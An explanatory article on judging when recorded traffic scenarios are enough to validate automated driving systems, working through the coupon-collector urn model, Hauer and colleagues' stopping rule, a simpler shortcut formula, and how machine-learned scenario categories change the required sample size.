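# How many recorded driving scenarios are enough? The urn model and the completeness of scenario datasets for automated driving

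## Why recording has to stop, and what is being counted

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, including steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the term ADS applies to Levels 3, 4 and 5, according to FAME's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system handles its own failures, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere.

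Below Level 5, every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, traffic) its developer designed it for. One developer might specify motorways in daylight, without ice, up to 130 km/h, and another the centre of a single city. The ODD determines which traffic the developer has to know about. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) point out that drivers on a German motorway must keep to the right-hand lane where they can, while American drivers need not. They also note that cyclists in many European city centres have their own lanes, while in India they mostly share the road with cars.

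In scenario-based testing, developers record real traffic to find out what happens inside an ODD, sort the recordings into kinds of situation and test the ADS in each kind, mostly in simulation. This process has no natural end, because anyone can think of one more situation. Adding a single unfamiliar object to an ordinary scene can be enough to challenge a system, and Hauer and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo. Somebody therefore has to decide when the recordings suffice and be able to defend that decision to a regulator. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, effective from January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They include a shared method for validating such vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

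### Why not simply drive far enough?

A developer could skip the sorting and count kilometres instead, driving the vehicle until its accident record can be compared with that of human drivers. In 2016 the automotive engineers Wachenfeld and Winner calculated how far that would be, based on fatal accidents. German motorways had about one fatal accident per 662 million km. Wachenfeld and Winner treated accidents as independent random events, so the chance of having none over a test distance is $e^{-\lambda}$, where λ is the expected number of accidents over that distance.

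A vehicle exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance ($e^{-3}$) of covering three of those intervals, about 2 billion km, without a fatal accident. A clean record over that distance would therefore be decent evidence that a vehicle is no worse than human drivers. But a vehicle would have to be 4.3 times as safe as human drivers to have even a 50% chance of passing this test. To give the same chance to a vehicle only twice as safe, Wachenfeld and Winner had to allow five fatal accidents and increase the distance to about ten intervals.

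That is the origin of the 6.61 billion km that later papers quote. It is the distance needed to compare one ADS statistically with human motorway drivers, under assumptions that Wachenfeld and Winner said they had chosen freely. Hauer and colleagues cite it as the distance needed to encounter at least one fatal accident, but the average distance between fatal accidents is only a tenth of that. The figure is also not an estimate of how much traffic a developer must record to see every kind of situation.

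Mercedes-Benz drove 36 million test kilometres before releasing one generation of its E-Class, less than a hundredth of the distance required for motorways. A change to the system could mean driving the whole distance again. The test is longer for types of road where human drivers are safer, which is why the motorway figure is so much higher than the 2.1 billion km that the same calculation gives for all German roads.

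Nobody proposed to drive 6.61 billion km before release. The estimate now matters mostly as a historical argument that helped turn the field towards scenarios. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, still gave "billions of kilometers" as the reason for this change. Road testing remains part of recent proposals, however. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, proposed proving reliability through real-world road tests. The proposal for a UN technical regulation on ADS, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, combines road tests with simulation and test tracks, a documented safety case, and monitoring after deployment.

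### One cut-in, from the road to a test

A scenario is a short stretch of traffic as it develops over time. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) describes a drive as a continuous sequence of scenarios, some of which overlap. Each is described from the position of the ego vehicle, the vehicle whose situation is under study.

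Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, follow a single example through the early steps. A production car (the ego vehicle) is driving behind another car in the right-hand lane, both at a steady speed. A third car overtakes the ego vehicle on the left, moves into the gap in front of it and slows down. A little later, the third car speeds up again, returns to the left lane and overtakes the car ahead.

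The ego vehicle's sensors record all this as streams of numbers. From these, software tracks how far each vehicle has travelled along its lane and how far it is from the lane's centre line. At every moment, it labels each vehicle with exactly one lengthwise action (such as braking) and one sideways action (such as changing lane). It then finds the cut-in by searching these labels for a matching pattern.

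The labels leave out speeds and distances, which are needed to tell a harmless cut-in from a near miss. So Reichenbächer and colleagues also fit a curve to each action, in their example a fifth-degree polynomial with six coefficients. For a lane change they fit two curves, one before the car crosses the line and one after. Software can then use the labels and curves to rebuild the scene in a simulator.

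At this point the recording is still one event, and it becomes useful for counting when someone assigns it to a scenario category, a class of similar scenarios. The category "cut-in", for example, covers every case in which another vehicle changes lane to become the one directly ahead, at whatever speed and distance. Some papers call a category a "scenario type" or "scenario class". The list of categories a developer works with is the catalogue. Experts have often written catalogues from experience, and Glasmacher and colleagues object that such lists are hard to check for gaps because the assumptions and reasoning behind them are missing.

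De Gelder and colleagues searched for ten categories of scenario in highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways that covers more than 40,000 km of driving. They found roughly 237,000 scenarios, of which 2,992, a little over 1%, were cut-ins. By far the most common category was following a vehicle that cruises ahead in the same lane, with 102,308 cases. The rarest was the ego vehicle merging into an occupied lane, with 819. Even ordinary motorway events differ greatly in frequency, and the categories that worry developers are those rare enough to be missing from the footage altogether.

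The last step is the test case, and here a developer cannot just replay the recording. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a lane change. Suppose one version of an ADS moves into a gap between two cars and leaves too little distance to one of them, which exposes a fault. The engineers make the next version more cautious, and in the same scene it does not change lanes at all. The old test then can't be used to assess how the new version changes lanes. The category still applies, but testers have to generate new cases from it for every version of the system. Hauer and colleagues advise looking for extreme cases, which for the cut-in could mean a smaller gap or harder braking than any recorded.

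### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When developers say that their recordings are sufficient, they could mean that they know all the categories, that they have recorded each one in enough variety, or that the ADS behaves safely in each.

The highD cut-ins show how these differ. One recording is enough to establish that cut-ins exist, and the other 2,991 add nothing to that. For variety, the total can be misleading. Only 161 of the cut-ins had a vehicle right beside the ego vehicle in the left lane, where it would block an escape to that side, so a developer who cares about blocked escapes has a much smaller dataset than 2,992 suggests. For safety, the footage shows only human drivers, and more hours of it would not show what a particular ADS would do in their place.

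The urn model treats recorded scenarios as random draws from an urn of categories, and it addresses only whether all the categories are known. Hauer and colleagues split the problem of when to stop testing into whether the tests include every type of scenario and whether they include enough instances of each type. They explicitly address only the first question. Their answer does not cover categories rarer than a chosen threshold.

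Authors use the terms "completeness" and "coverage" differently. Glasmacher and colleagues treat completeness as a yes-or-no property. A set of scenario categories is sufficiently complete for a given use if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. Coverage is the measurable extent to which scenarios represent an ODD or some other predefined set. The distinction makes sense because speeds and gaps vary continuously, so no list could contain every individual cut-in. One can still ask whether the catalogue has all the categories it needs and, separately, how much of the range within each category the data cover.

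De Gelder and colleagues adopt the same meaning of coverage and add a practical condition from earlier work on testing robots, that coverage should be measured as a percentage and 100% should be achievable. The number of kilometres driven fails this condition because there is no total to divide it by. They use "completeness" differently, to mean the extent to which data are free from missing values, such as a vehicle's path that is absent from the recording. Completeness in this sense is a matter of degree, and they leave measuring it to future research. A dataset could be complete in their sense and still lack a whole category of scenario. A developer deciding whether to stop recording needs the yes-or-no sense, although statistics can only give a probability that the dataset is complete in that sense.

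### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, brings these questions together (ISO, 2022). It deals with danger from systems in which nothing has broken. For example, an emergency braking system whose components all work as built might still mistake a road sign for a car ahead and brake hard on a clear motorway.

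Under the standard, each scenario falls into one of four areas, depending on whether developers know about it and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour by the system.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers work to move cases out of the right-hand column. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how finding a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and fixing the system moves it from area 2 to area 1. Developers must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly. For unknown ones, Reichenbächer and colleagues explain, they must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often each one occurs and how severe its outcome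 is.

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, found that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but no method or metric for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. An urn calculation can fill part of this gap. It concerns only whether scenarios are known or unknown, so it counts a harmless new category the same as a lethal one. Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the ADS, and can change with the next version of the software.

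There are three main answers to when recording can stop. Developers can combine them, but they rest on different kinds of evidence. Hauer and colleagues would stop once the sample is large enough that another category more common than a chosen threshold would already have appeared in it, with a probability of 95% or 99%. De Gelder and colleagues start from a written description of the ODD and measure what percentage of it the recorded scenarios cover. The third answer is to accept that some situations will appear only after release and to watch for them while vehicles are in service. ISO added a separate clause on this phase to the 2022 edition of its standard.

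## The urn model: from category frequencies to a required number of recordings

Hauer and colleagues base their stopping rule on the coupon collector's problem from probability theory. Their example is a fan collecting football pictures during a World Cup. Each purchase brings one random picture, possibly a duplicate, and the problem is to work out how many purchases it will take to fill the album.

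Suppose first that all N pictures are equally common. A collector who still lacks k of them has a probability k/N of getting a new one with each purchase, so the next new picture takes N/k purchases on average. Adding these averages for every picture gives an expected total of N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) purchases. *The Coupon Collector's Problem* (Ferrante and Saltalamacchia, 2014) gives a total of about 519 for an album of 100 pictures. The last seven pictures account for half of those purchases.

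Traffic is more like an album in which some pictures are far scarcer than others. De Moivre published the problem in 1708, but according to Ferrante and Saltalamacchia, von Schelling was the first to obtain the waiting time for unequal probabilities, in 1954. Such an album always takes longer to complete on average than one of the same size whose pictures are equally common, and the average grows without limit as one picture becomes rarer. If an album has two pictures, one making up 90% of purchases and the other 10%, completing it takes 10.1 purchases on average, and getting the scarce picture alone takes 10.

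In the urn model, recording a scenario is like drawing a ball from an urn. The ball's colour represents the scenario's category, and the ball goes back into the urn after each draw, so the odds never change. The share of balls with a given colour is that category's occurrence probability, the chance that a randomly chosen scenario from the ODD belongs to it.

### The procedure

A developer starts with R recorded scenarios, already sorted into N categories. Hauer and colleagues then proceed as follows.

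1. Count the scenarios in each category and divide by R. This gives an estimated occurrence probability for every known category.
2. Add one hypothetical category that nobody has discovered yet, with an occurrence probability of p_new. This is the rarity threshold.
3. Multiply all the other probabilities by 1 − p_new, so that the total is 1 again.
4. Have a computer draw categories at random with these probabilities until it has drawn every one at least once, including the hypothetical one. Note how many draws that took, and repeat the exercise many thousands of times.
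5. Choose a confidence level τ (tau), usually 0.95 or 0.99. Find the smallest number S for which at least that share of the repetitions had finished by draw S.
6. Compare S with R. If R is larger, and no unknown category has turned up, stop recording. Otherwise record more and begin again with the new counts.

The hypothetical category lets the developer argue that no other category as common as p_new exists, because a sample of this size would very probably have included one. Without the hypothetical category, the calculation would only show how long it takes to find categories the developer already has, which Hauer and colleagues call "of limited interest".

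The share in step 5 estimates the coverage probability, the chance that a sample of a given size contains at least one scenario of every category. If X is the number of draws needed to see every category, the coverage probability of a sample of S scenarios is P(X ≤ S).

Hauer and colleagues apply this to an invented motorway dataset with 45 categories and 50,000 recorded scenarios. The rarest of the 45 has an occurrence probability of 0.003, so the developer has 150 recordings of it. The hypothetical category is thirty times rarer, at 0.0001. With τ at 0.99, the simulation gives S = 46,561. The developer already has more scenarios than that and can stop recording. But a developer who also cares about categories with a probability of 0.00001 would need 512,982 scenarios, more than ten times the number recorded.

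The choice of p_new can determine whether a dataset is large enough, since the same recordings are enough at one threshold and far too few at the other. Hauer and colleagues take both p_new and τ as given, and admit that suitable values are difficult to choose in advance.

### Why a developer might want this rule

Manufacturers and suppliers usually hold databases of real drives, and Hauer and colleagues say that these companies also have counts of how often each category occurs in different places and driving tasks. The rule uses only this data, so it needs no crash statistics or model of the vehicle. A new software version does not invalidate the calculation, because it concerns the traffic rather than the driving system.

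The rule also gives numbers that a company can reach. De Gelder and colleagues' count in the highD motorway recordings works out at about six scenarios per kilometre. At that density, 46,561 scenarios take about 8,000 km of driving, whereas Wachenfeld and Winner calculated that a statistical comparison with human drivers would take 6.61 billion km. The two figures support very different claims, and the density depends on how finely the software divides a drive into scenarios. At the same density, a category at the threshold of one scenario in 10,000 would turn up about once every 1,700 km. The rule does not cover rarer categories.

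Catalogues previously had no comparable check. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021), in *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme*, point out that experts usually define the categories and that there are no obvious criteria for whether their list is complete. They spend most of the article arguing against replaying recorded drives as test cases. They think the fundamental value of recordings is instead in working out how many drives are needed to demonstrate that a list is complete, and in comparing experts' lists with categories that software finds by itself.

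### Is the simulation necessary?

Hauer and colleagues do give a formula for the average number of draws needed to see all N categories:

$$E(X) = \int_0^{\infty}\left(1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-e^{-p_i x}\right)\right)dx$$

Here N includes the hypothetical category and $p_i$ is the occurrence probability of category i. The average is too low for a stopping rule. If one category is much rarer than the others, E(X) is close to 1/p_new, and a sample of that size still misses the rare category 37% of the time. A developer needs the number of draws that suffices in 95% or 99% of cases.

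Hauer and colleagues write that "there is no analytical solution available" for that probability, so they estimate it by simulation. They first run 1,000 repetitions to see how widely the number of draws varies, then calculate how many repetitions they need to estimate the average to within 1% at 95% confidence. When one rare category largely determines the number of draws, the standard deviation is about equal to the average, and this precision requires about 38,000 repetitions.

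The statement about the missing solution is wrong. An exact formula exists, and Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, use it to decide how many times to run a randomised computer program in order to expose a bug:

$$P(X>S)=\sum_{J\neq\emptyset}(-1)^{|J|+1}\left(1-P_J\right)^S$$

J is any group of one or more categories, |J| is the number of categories in it, and $P_J$ is their combined occurrence probability. The term $(1-P_J)^S$ is the probability that S draws include nothing from the group.

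The inclusion-exclusion formula gives the probability that a sample misses at least one category. It first adds the probabilities of missing each category. This counts samples that miss two categories twice, so the formula subtracts the probability of missing each pair. That subtracts too much for samples that miss three, so the formula adds back the probability of missing each triple, and it continues alternating in this way up to the set of all categories.

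An exact solution exists, but the number of groups can make it impractical to compute. Christensen and colleagues have only two outcomes, a passed check and a failed one, so their sum has three terms. Hauer's motorway example has 46 categories, including the hypothetical one, and therefore about 70 trillion groups. Ferrante and Saltalamacchia warn that the exact formulas for unequal probabilities, though compact, are "computationally extraordinarily heavy".

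But an approximation with one factor per category does the job:

$$P(X\le S)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-e^{-p_i S}\right)$$

A spreadsheet can evaluate this instantly. It was also already available, because the same product appears in the integral for the average. Ferrante and Saltalamacchia, whom Hauer and colleagues cite for that integral, derive it from the product.

Instead of drawing exactly S scenarios, the derivation assumes that scenarios arrive at random moments, on average one per minute. Each category then arrives in its own stream, at an average rate of $p_i$ per minute. *Extremality and Limit Laws for the Siblings of the Coupon Collector* (2026) explains that this is allowed because merging the separate streams, if they are independent Poisson processes (arrivals at random moments with a constant average rate), produces exactly the same random sequence of categories as the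 urn does.

The chance that category i has not arrived after t minutes is $e^{-p_i t}$. Because the streams are independent, the chance that every category has arrived is the product of the individual chances $1 - e^{-p_i t}$. With a fixed number of draws, the categories are not quite independent, because a draw that goes to one category cannot go to another, but the difference is tiny for samples of thousands. Probabilists still use this product. *Equal probabilities maximize the expected deficit* (Doumas and Spektor, 2026) starts from it in a proof about collectors who pass their duplicates on to younger siblings.

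Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) repeated the belief that only simulation works in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, where they applied the method to categories found by machine. They calculated that they needed trillions of repetitions, but used 100,000 because more would have taken too much computing. Their formula gives a number in the trillions if the permitted error is 0.01 of a draw, whereas Hauer and colleagues had allowed 1% of the average. Both teams could have used the product instead, which requires no repetitions.

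### Four distributions, and the number that decides

Hauer and colleagues tested the procedure on four lists of occurrence probabilities, three of them fictional. They concede that the fictional lists could be far from reality.

Two of the fictional lists describe a motorway. The first has 15 categories after 1,000 recorded scenarios, and the rarest has an occurrence probability of 0.025. The second is meant to show the same collection after 50,000 scenarios and has 45 categories. This growth does not fit the urn model very well. If all 45 categories had occurrence probabilities of at least 0.003, 1,000 independent draws would on average miss about two of them at most, but the first list lacks 30. The mismatch does not affect the calculated values of S, because each list is simulated separately, but the two lists together are a poor illustration of how new categories appear as more scenarios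 are drawn from an urn.

The list based on data describes city driving. Zhao, Guo and Jia (2017), in *TrafficNet*, sorted recordings from a large US trial around Ann Arbor, Michigan, into six kinds of event. Driving with nobody ahead accounts for 440,001 events and encounters with cyclists for 1,270. The six counts add up to 656,291 (the printed total of 565,291 looks like an error), so the share of cyclist encounters is 0.0019. This is the lowest probability in the list of Hauer and colleagues, who treat the list as the state of a collection after 1,000 scenarios. They then invented an extended list of 30 categories to represent the collection after 50,000 scenarios. Many of these categories are very rare, and the rarest have a probability of 0.0001.

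The table gives the values of S that Hauer and colleagues obtained by running each combination 30 times. The last column, which is not theirs, comes from a shortcut that ignores all categories except the hypothetical one.

| p_new | τ | Motorway, 15 categories | Motorway, 45 categories | City, 6 categories | City, 30 categories | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2,991 | 3,001 | 3,063 | 46,007 | 2,994 |
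| 0.001 | 0.99 | 4,608 | 4,594 | 4,634 | 62,250 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 0.95 | 29,966 | 30,312 | 29,988 | 47,876 | 29,956 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 45,930 | 46,561 | 45,881 | 63,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.00001 | 0.95 | 332,544 | 333,595 | 299,330 | 299,600 | 299,572 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 510,755 | 512,982 | 460,993 | 458,658 | 460,515 |

In most of the table, the required number of recordings at a given p_new and τ is nearly the same for 15 motorway categories as for 45, and for motorway traffic as for city traffic. Hauer and colleagues noticed this and explained that a category much rarer than all the others becomes "dominant". By the time the computer has drawn it once, it has usually drawn every other category many times.

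The shortcut takes this to its conclusion. The chance that S independent draws all miss a category with probability p_new is $(1-p_{new})^S$. Setting this equal to 1 − τ and solving for S gives

$$S\approx\frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p_{new})}$$

For p_new = 0.001 and τ = 0.95, the result is 2,994, and the simulation gave 2,991. Christensen and colleagues provide a check from outside the field of driving. They use the exact formula to calculate that a program must run 390 times to have a 98% chance of exposing a bug that occurs in 1% of runs. The shortcut also gives 390 after rounding up.

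Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the shortcut at 95% confidence is S ≈ 3/p_new. At 99% it is about 4.6/p_new. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore requires about 50% more recordings, while a threshold ten times lower requires ten times as many at any confidence level.

One can also use the rule in reverse to find the threshold that a given number of recordings supports. With 50,000 recordings, the threshold is about 0.00006 at 95% confidence, or one scenario in 16,700, and about 0.00009 at 99%. A developer who reports this threshold doesn't have to choose p_new beforehand, but somebody still has to decide whether one in 16,700 is good enough.

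Medical researchers have used the same arithmetic for decades, under the name "rule of three". If none of n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the 95% upper limit for its probability is 3/n. *Missing data as data* attributes the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, while *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version for confidence levels other than 95%.

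*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for it. The last question also applies to traffic. Zhao and colleagues fixed six kinds of event in advance and searched the data for those, which, as Hauer and colleagues observe, prevents the discovery of a seventh. The highD search for ten categories had the same limitation. However many scenarios such a search returns, the absence of a new category is not evidence that none exists, because the software could not have recorded one. The rule works only if a person or program examines whatever fits no existing category.

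### Where the table departs from the shortcut

At p_new = 0.00001, the figures for both motorway lists are about 11% too high, while those for the two city lists are within half a percent of the shortcut. The gap is at least ten times the standard deviation that Hauer and colleagues report over their 30 runs, so chance does not explain it. The other motorway categories do not explain it either, because they are hundreds of times more common than the hypothetical one and have no influence at samples of this size.

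With 0.000009 in place of 0.00001, the shortcut gives 332,858 and 511,683, close to the published motorway values at both confidence levels. A mistyped or rounded probability in the motorway runs would explain the gap. Neither the comparison nor this explanation comes from Hauer and colleagues, and without their code the explanation remains a guess. In the worked example, the developer who wants to exclude categories at 0.00001 needs about 460,500 scenarios rather than 512,982, but 50,000 is too few either way.

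The result for the 30-category city list differs from the shortcut for a better reason. At p_new = 0.001, the list requires 46,007 scenarios, about fifteen times as many as the other lists. Fifteen of its known categories have occurrence probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, so the hypothetical category, at 0.001, is easier to find than any of them. The computer draws it early and then spends most of the run drawing until the rare categories that the developer already knows have appeared.

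After 46,007 draws, a category with a probability of 0.0001 still has a 1% chance of being missing. Five such categories would together use up the 5% that τ = 0.95 allows, and five also fits the published value at τ = 0.99. Lowering p_new to 0.0001 in effect adds a sixth. The product formula then gives about 47,700 draws, and the table has 47,876. The hypothetical category becomes the rarest by a wide margin only at p_new = 0.00001, where the list follows the same pattern as the others.

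The rule gives an odd result in this case. Suppose the developer with the 30-category list wants to be 99% sure of having missed no category as common as one scenario in 1,000. The required S is 62,250, so the developer, who has 50,000 scenarios, must record 12,250 more. Yet the chance that 50,000 draws all miss a category that common is less than one in a billion billion. The extra scenarios would only make it likely that a fresh sample would contain every known category again, and the developer already has recordings of all of those.

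The known categories also make S less reliable here. An estimated probability of 0.0001 in a collection of 50,000 is based on five recordings, which are compatible with a true probability from about a third of that to more than twice as much, and S changes accordingly. The shortcut is better for a developer who wants to know only whether something is missing, because it contains no estimated frequencies. The full calculation can delay the decision to stop but can't bring it forward.

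Either way, the calculation accounts for only one undiscovered category. If there are many rare ones, the chance that the sample lacks at least one of them is higher than 1 − τ.

### What the 99 per cent refers to

From the example with 45 categories, Hauer and colleagues conclude that "with a probability of 99% there exists no new scenario" with an occurrence probability of 0.0001 or higher. That does not follow, because the 99% is the chance that the sample contains such a category if it exists. They read it as the chance that the category does not exist, given that the sample lacks it.

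The two can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 developers each record enough for τ = 0.95, and 900 of them have a catalogue that lacks a category at the threshold. Of those 900, 855 find their missing category and 45 do not. The other 100 have no missing category to find. So 145 developers find nothing new, and 45 of them, or 31%, still lack a category. Someone who took 1 − τ as the chance that such a developer still lacks one would have expected 5%.

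The 31% depends on the 900, which reflects how likely a gap was before anyone looked at the recordings. The urn model does not include that probability. If only half of the catalogues have a gap, 5% of the developers who find nothing are wrong, as the naive reading suggests. At τ = 0.99, about 1% are wrong if the initial probability of a gap is 0.5, and about 8% if it is 0.9. Hauer and colleagues' sentence is therefore roughly right for a developer who began with no opinion either way, but too strong for one who had reason to expect gaps.

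The starting chance should be high for an expert list that nobody has yet compared with real traffic, and much lower for a catalogue that has held up in several earlier collections in the same ODD. Most scenario types that people can imagine are rarer than any practical threshold, so the opening remark by Hauer and colleagues that one can always come up with another type is not in itself a reason for pessimism. At most 10,000 categories can have a probability of 0.0001 or more, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Reasonable people will disagree about the exact starting chance, and a regulator may not accept the developer's value.

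A pessimistic starting assumption requires only modestly more recordings, because the chance of missing a category shrinks exponentially as recordings accumulate. If the starting chance that a category is missing is 0.9, reducing it to 5% takes about 5.1/p_new scenarios instead of 3/p_new. A starting chance of 0.99 raises the requirement to only about 7.5/p_new. These figures assume a category exactly at the threshold, which is the hardest case because a more common one is less likely to be missed.

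The same slip occurs outside driving. Christensen and colleagues correctly state their guarantee as the probability of triggering a failure if the program has a bug. A few lines later, they write that a program that passes every run has the desired property with that same probability. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to the ways people misinterpret such quantities.

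A developer can avoid the problem by wording the result as a statement about the recordings. In the motorway example, the developer would say that if another category made up one scenario in 10,000, then 50,000 independent recordings would have included it with a probability of 99.3%.

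## Categories found by machine: how their number changes the answer

Hauer and colleagues tried the urn calculation on lists of categories that people had written or invented. Roßberg and colleagues, at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt and Audi, instead used a neural network to form categories from motorway recordings. They produced catalogues of three sizes and ran the urn calculation on each.

Roßberg and colleagues argue for the method on the grounds that it needs less expert knowledge. Rules with fixed thresholds can identify scenarios accurately, but somebody has to write them, and traffic varies too much for anyone to write an exhaustive set. Roßberg and colleagues see the same weakness in the descriptive tags that De Gelder and colleagues use to measure coverage. Experts choose the tags, and a kind of scenario that no tag describes goes unnoticed. Roßberg and colleagues consider the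 urn model less dependent on experts, though not entirely independent of them.

### How the network forms categories

The network is a clustering vector-quantised variational autoencoder (CVQ-VAE). An autoencoder is trained to compress its input and then rebuild the input from the compressed version. The CVQ-VAE compresses each scenario to a single entry from a fixed list, called the codebook, and each entry serves as a category.

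1. The input is three seconds of traffic. It gives the position and velocity of a target vehicle and up to eight neighbours, 25 times a second, which makes 2,700 numbers.
2. An encoder turns these into 64 numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with 64 dimensions.
3. The codebook contains Q points in the same space, where Q is a number that the researchers choose. The network finds the entry closest to the scenario's point, in straight-line distance, and assigns the scenario to that entry.
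4. A decoder receives only the entry and tries to rebuild the paths of all the vehicles from it. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt paths, and also pulls the entries and the scenarios assigned to them towards each other.
5. A simple classifier predicts what the target vehicle will do next: keep its lane, change to the left or change to the right. Wrong predictions add to the error, which discourages the network from grouping scenarios that end differently.
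6. During training, the network moves neglected entries towards scenarios.

The last step distinguishes the CVQ-VAE from its predecessor, the VQ-VAE, which is prone to codebook collapse. This means that most scenarios go to a few entries and the rest go unused. *Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) notes that the cause is not fully understood, but gives the usual intuition: entries that happen to lie near the data get more updates and improve, so the others fall further behind.

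The CVQ-VAE keeps a running average $N_q$ of the share of scenarios that go to entry q. It then shifts the entry $z_q$ towards the closest scenario point in the current batch, $\hat z_q$:

$$z_q \leftarrow (1-\alpha_q)\,z_q+\alpha_q\,\hat z_q,\qquad \alpha_q\approx e^{-10\,N_q Q/(1-\gamma)}$$

Here γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly the running average changes. If no scenario is assigned to an entry, $N_q$ is 0 and $\alpha_q$ is 1, so the entry moves to the nearest scenario. If an entry has an average share of the scenarios, $N_q = 1/Q$ and $\alpha_q$ is below 0.00005, so this step barely moves it.

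The revival step kept nearly all codebook entries in use. The CVQ-VAE used every entry in codebooks of 64 and 128, and 253 entries in a codebook of 256, whereas an earlier VQ-VAE from the same group had used 49 of its 60. Roßberg and colleagues found that the unused proportion grew further in larger codebooks. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) also reports that collapse can become particularly pronounced in large codebooks.

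Full use of the codebook can, however, add rare categories to the catalogue used in the urn calculation. An entry that stays empty drops out of the catalogue, but if the network revives it by moving it onto an isolated scenario, it can become a category with very few members. Some rare categories may therefore exist because the codebook had a spare entry rather than because the traffic contained a distinct kind of event.

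### Better categories, up to a point

Roßberg and colleagues used highD, the drone recordings of German motorways in which De Gelder and colleagues had counted cut-ins. They trained the network on 9,841 scenarios and kept another 4,217 for testing.

Roßberg and colleagues measured how mixed each category was in terms of the target vehicle's next manoeuvre. They used the Shannon entropy of the classifier's predictions, which is 0 if the classifier assigns all the probability to one manoeuvre and 1.585 if it assigns equal probability to all three. On the test data, average entropy was 0.56 with 64 categories, 0.53 with 128 and 0.35 with 253. A category whose predictions are split 87% to 13% between two manoeuvres has an entropy of about 0.56, and a split of 93% to 7% gives about 0.35. The VQ-VAE had reached 0.39, so only the largest CVQ-VAE catalogue had lower entropy. Roßberg and colleagues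 attribute part of this result to the lower weight they gave the classifier.

The rebuilt paths also became more accurate with more categories. The error on the test data fell from 4.40 with the smallest catalogue to 2.70 with the largest. This is expected, because an entry that stands for about 40 scenarios can resemble them more closely than one that stands for about 150.

But the finer categories hardly improved the network's predictions of what the target vehicle would do. With 64 categories, the network correctly predicted 85% to 87% of the cases of each manoeuvre in the test data, and with 253 it predicted 85% to 90%. Roßberg and colleagues had expected a clearer improvement. They conclude that prediction accuracy cannot determine the best number of categories, and that they have no other reliable measure. A developer therefore has little basis for choosing Q, although the choice strongly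 affects the urn calculation.

### The same recordings pass and fail

The table gives the number of recordings the urn calculation requires at τ = 0.95. The last row, which is not from Roßberg and colleagues, uses the shortcut that ignores every category except the hypothetical one.

| Categories in use | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
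| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |
| Shortcut | 2,994 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

At p_new = 0.001, the 9,841 training scenarios are two and a half times as many as the 64-category catalogue requires, but only a third of what the 128-category catalogue requires and little more than a quarter of what the largest one requires. Whether the developer may stop recording therefore depends on the number of categories set in the software. A developer whose dataset fails with 128 categories can make it pass by running the network again with 64, without recording any more scenarios.

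Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge a strong interest in choosing as few categories as possible, but warn that too few would put dissimilar scenarios together. A regulator who receives such a completeness claim would therefore want to know how the developer chose Q, and whether they did so before or after the calculation.

The results of Hauer and colleagues and those of Roßberg and colleagues are consistent, because in both studies the required number of scenarios depends mostly on the rarest category, whether known or hypothetical. Roßberg and colleagues nevertheless say that their results contradict Hauer's conclusion that the number of known categories does not seem to matter. They compare their results with Hauer's two motorway lists, where the hypothetical category was the rarest. They leave out Hauer's 30-category city list, where rare known categories raised the requirement, as they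 did in Roßberg's study.

The number of categories matters indirectly, because dividing the same traffic more finely produces rarer categories. In the column for p_new = 0.00001, the hypothetical category is about ten times rarer than a category that appears once in a dataset of 9,841 scenarios. The answer is then nearly the same for all three catalogues, as Hauer and colleagues would have predicted.

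### What a single recording can do

The jump from 3,853 to 29,986 probably comes from one recording. A singleton is a category that occurs exactly once in the data. Among R recordings, its estimated occurrence probability is 1/R, and the chance that S new draws all miss it is about $e^{-S/R}$. For a 95% chance of finding it again, this has to be 0.05, which gives

$$S = R\,\ln 20\approx 3R$$

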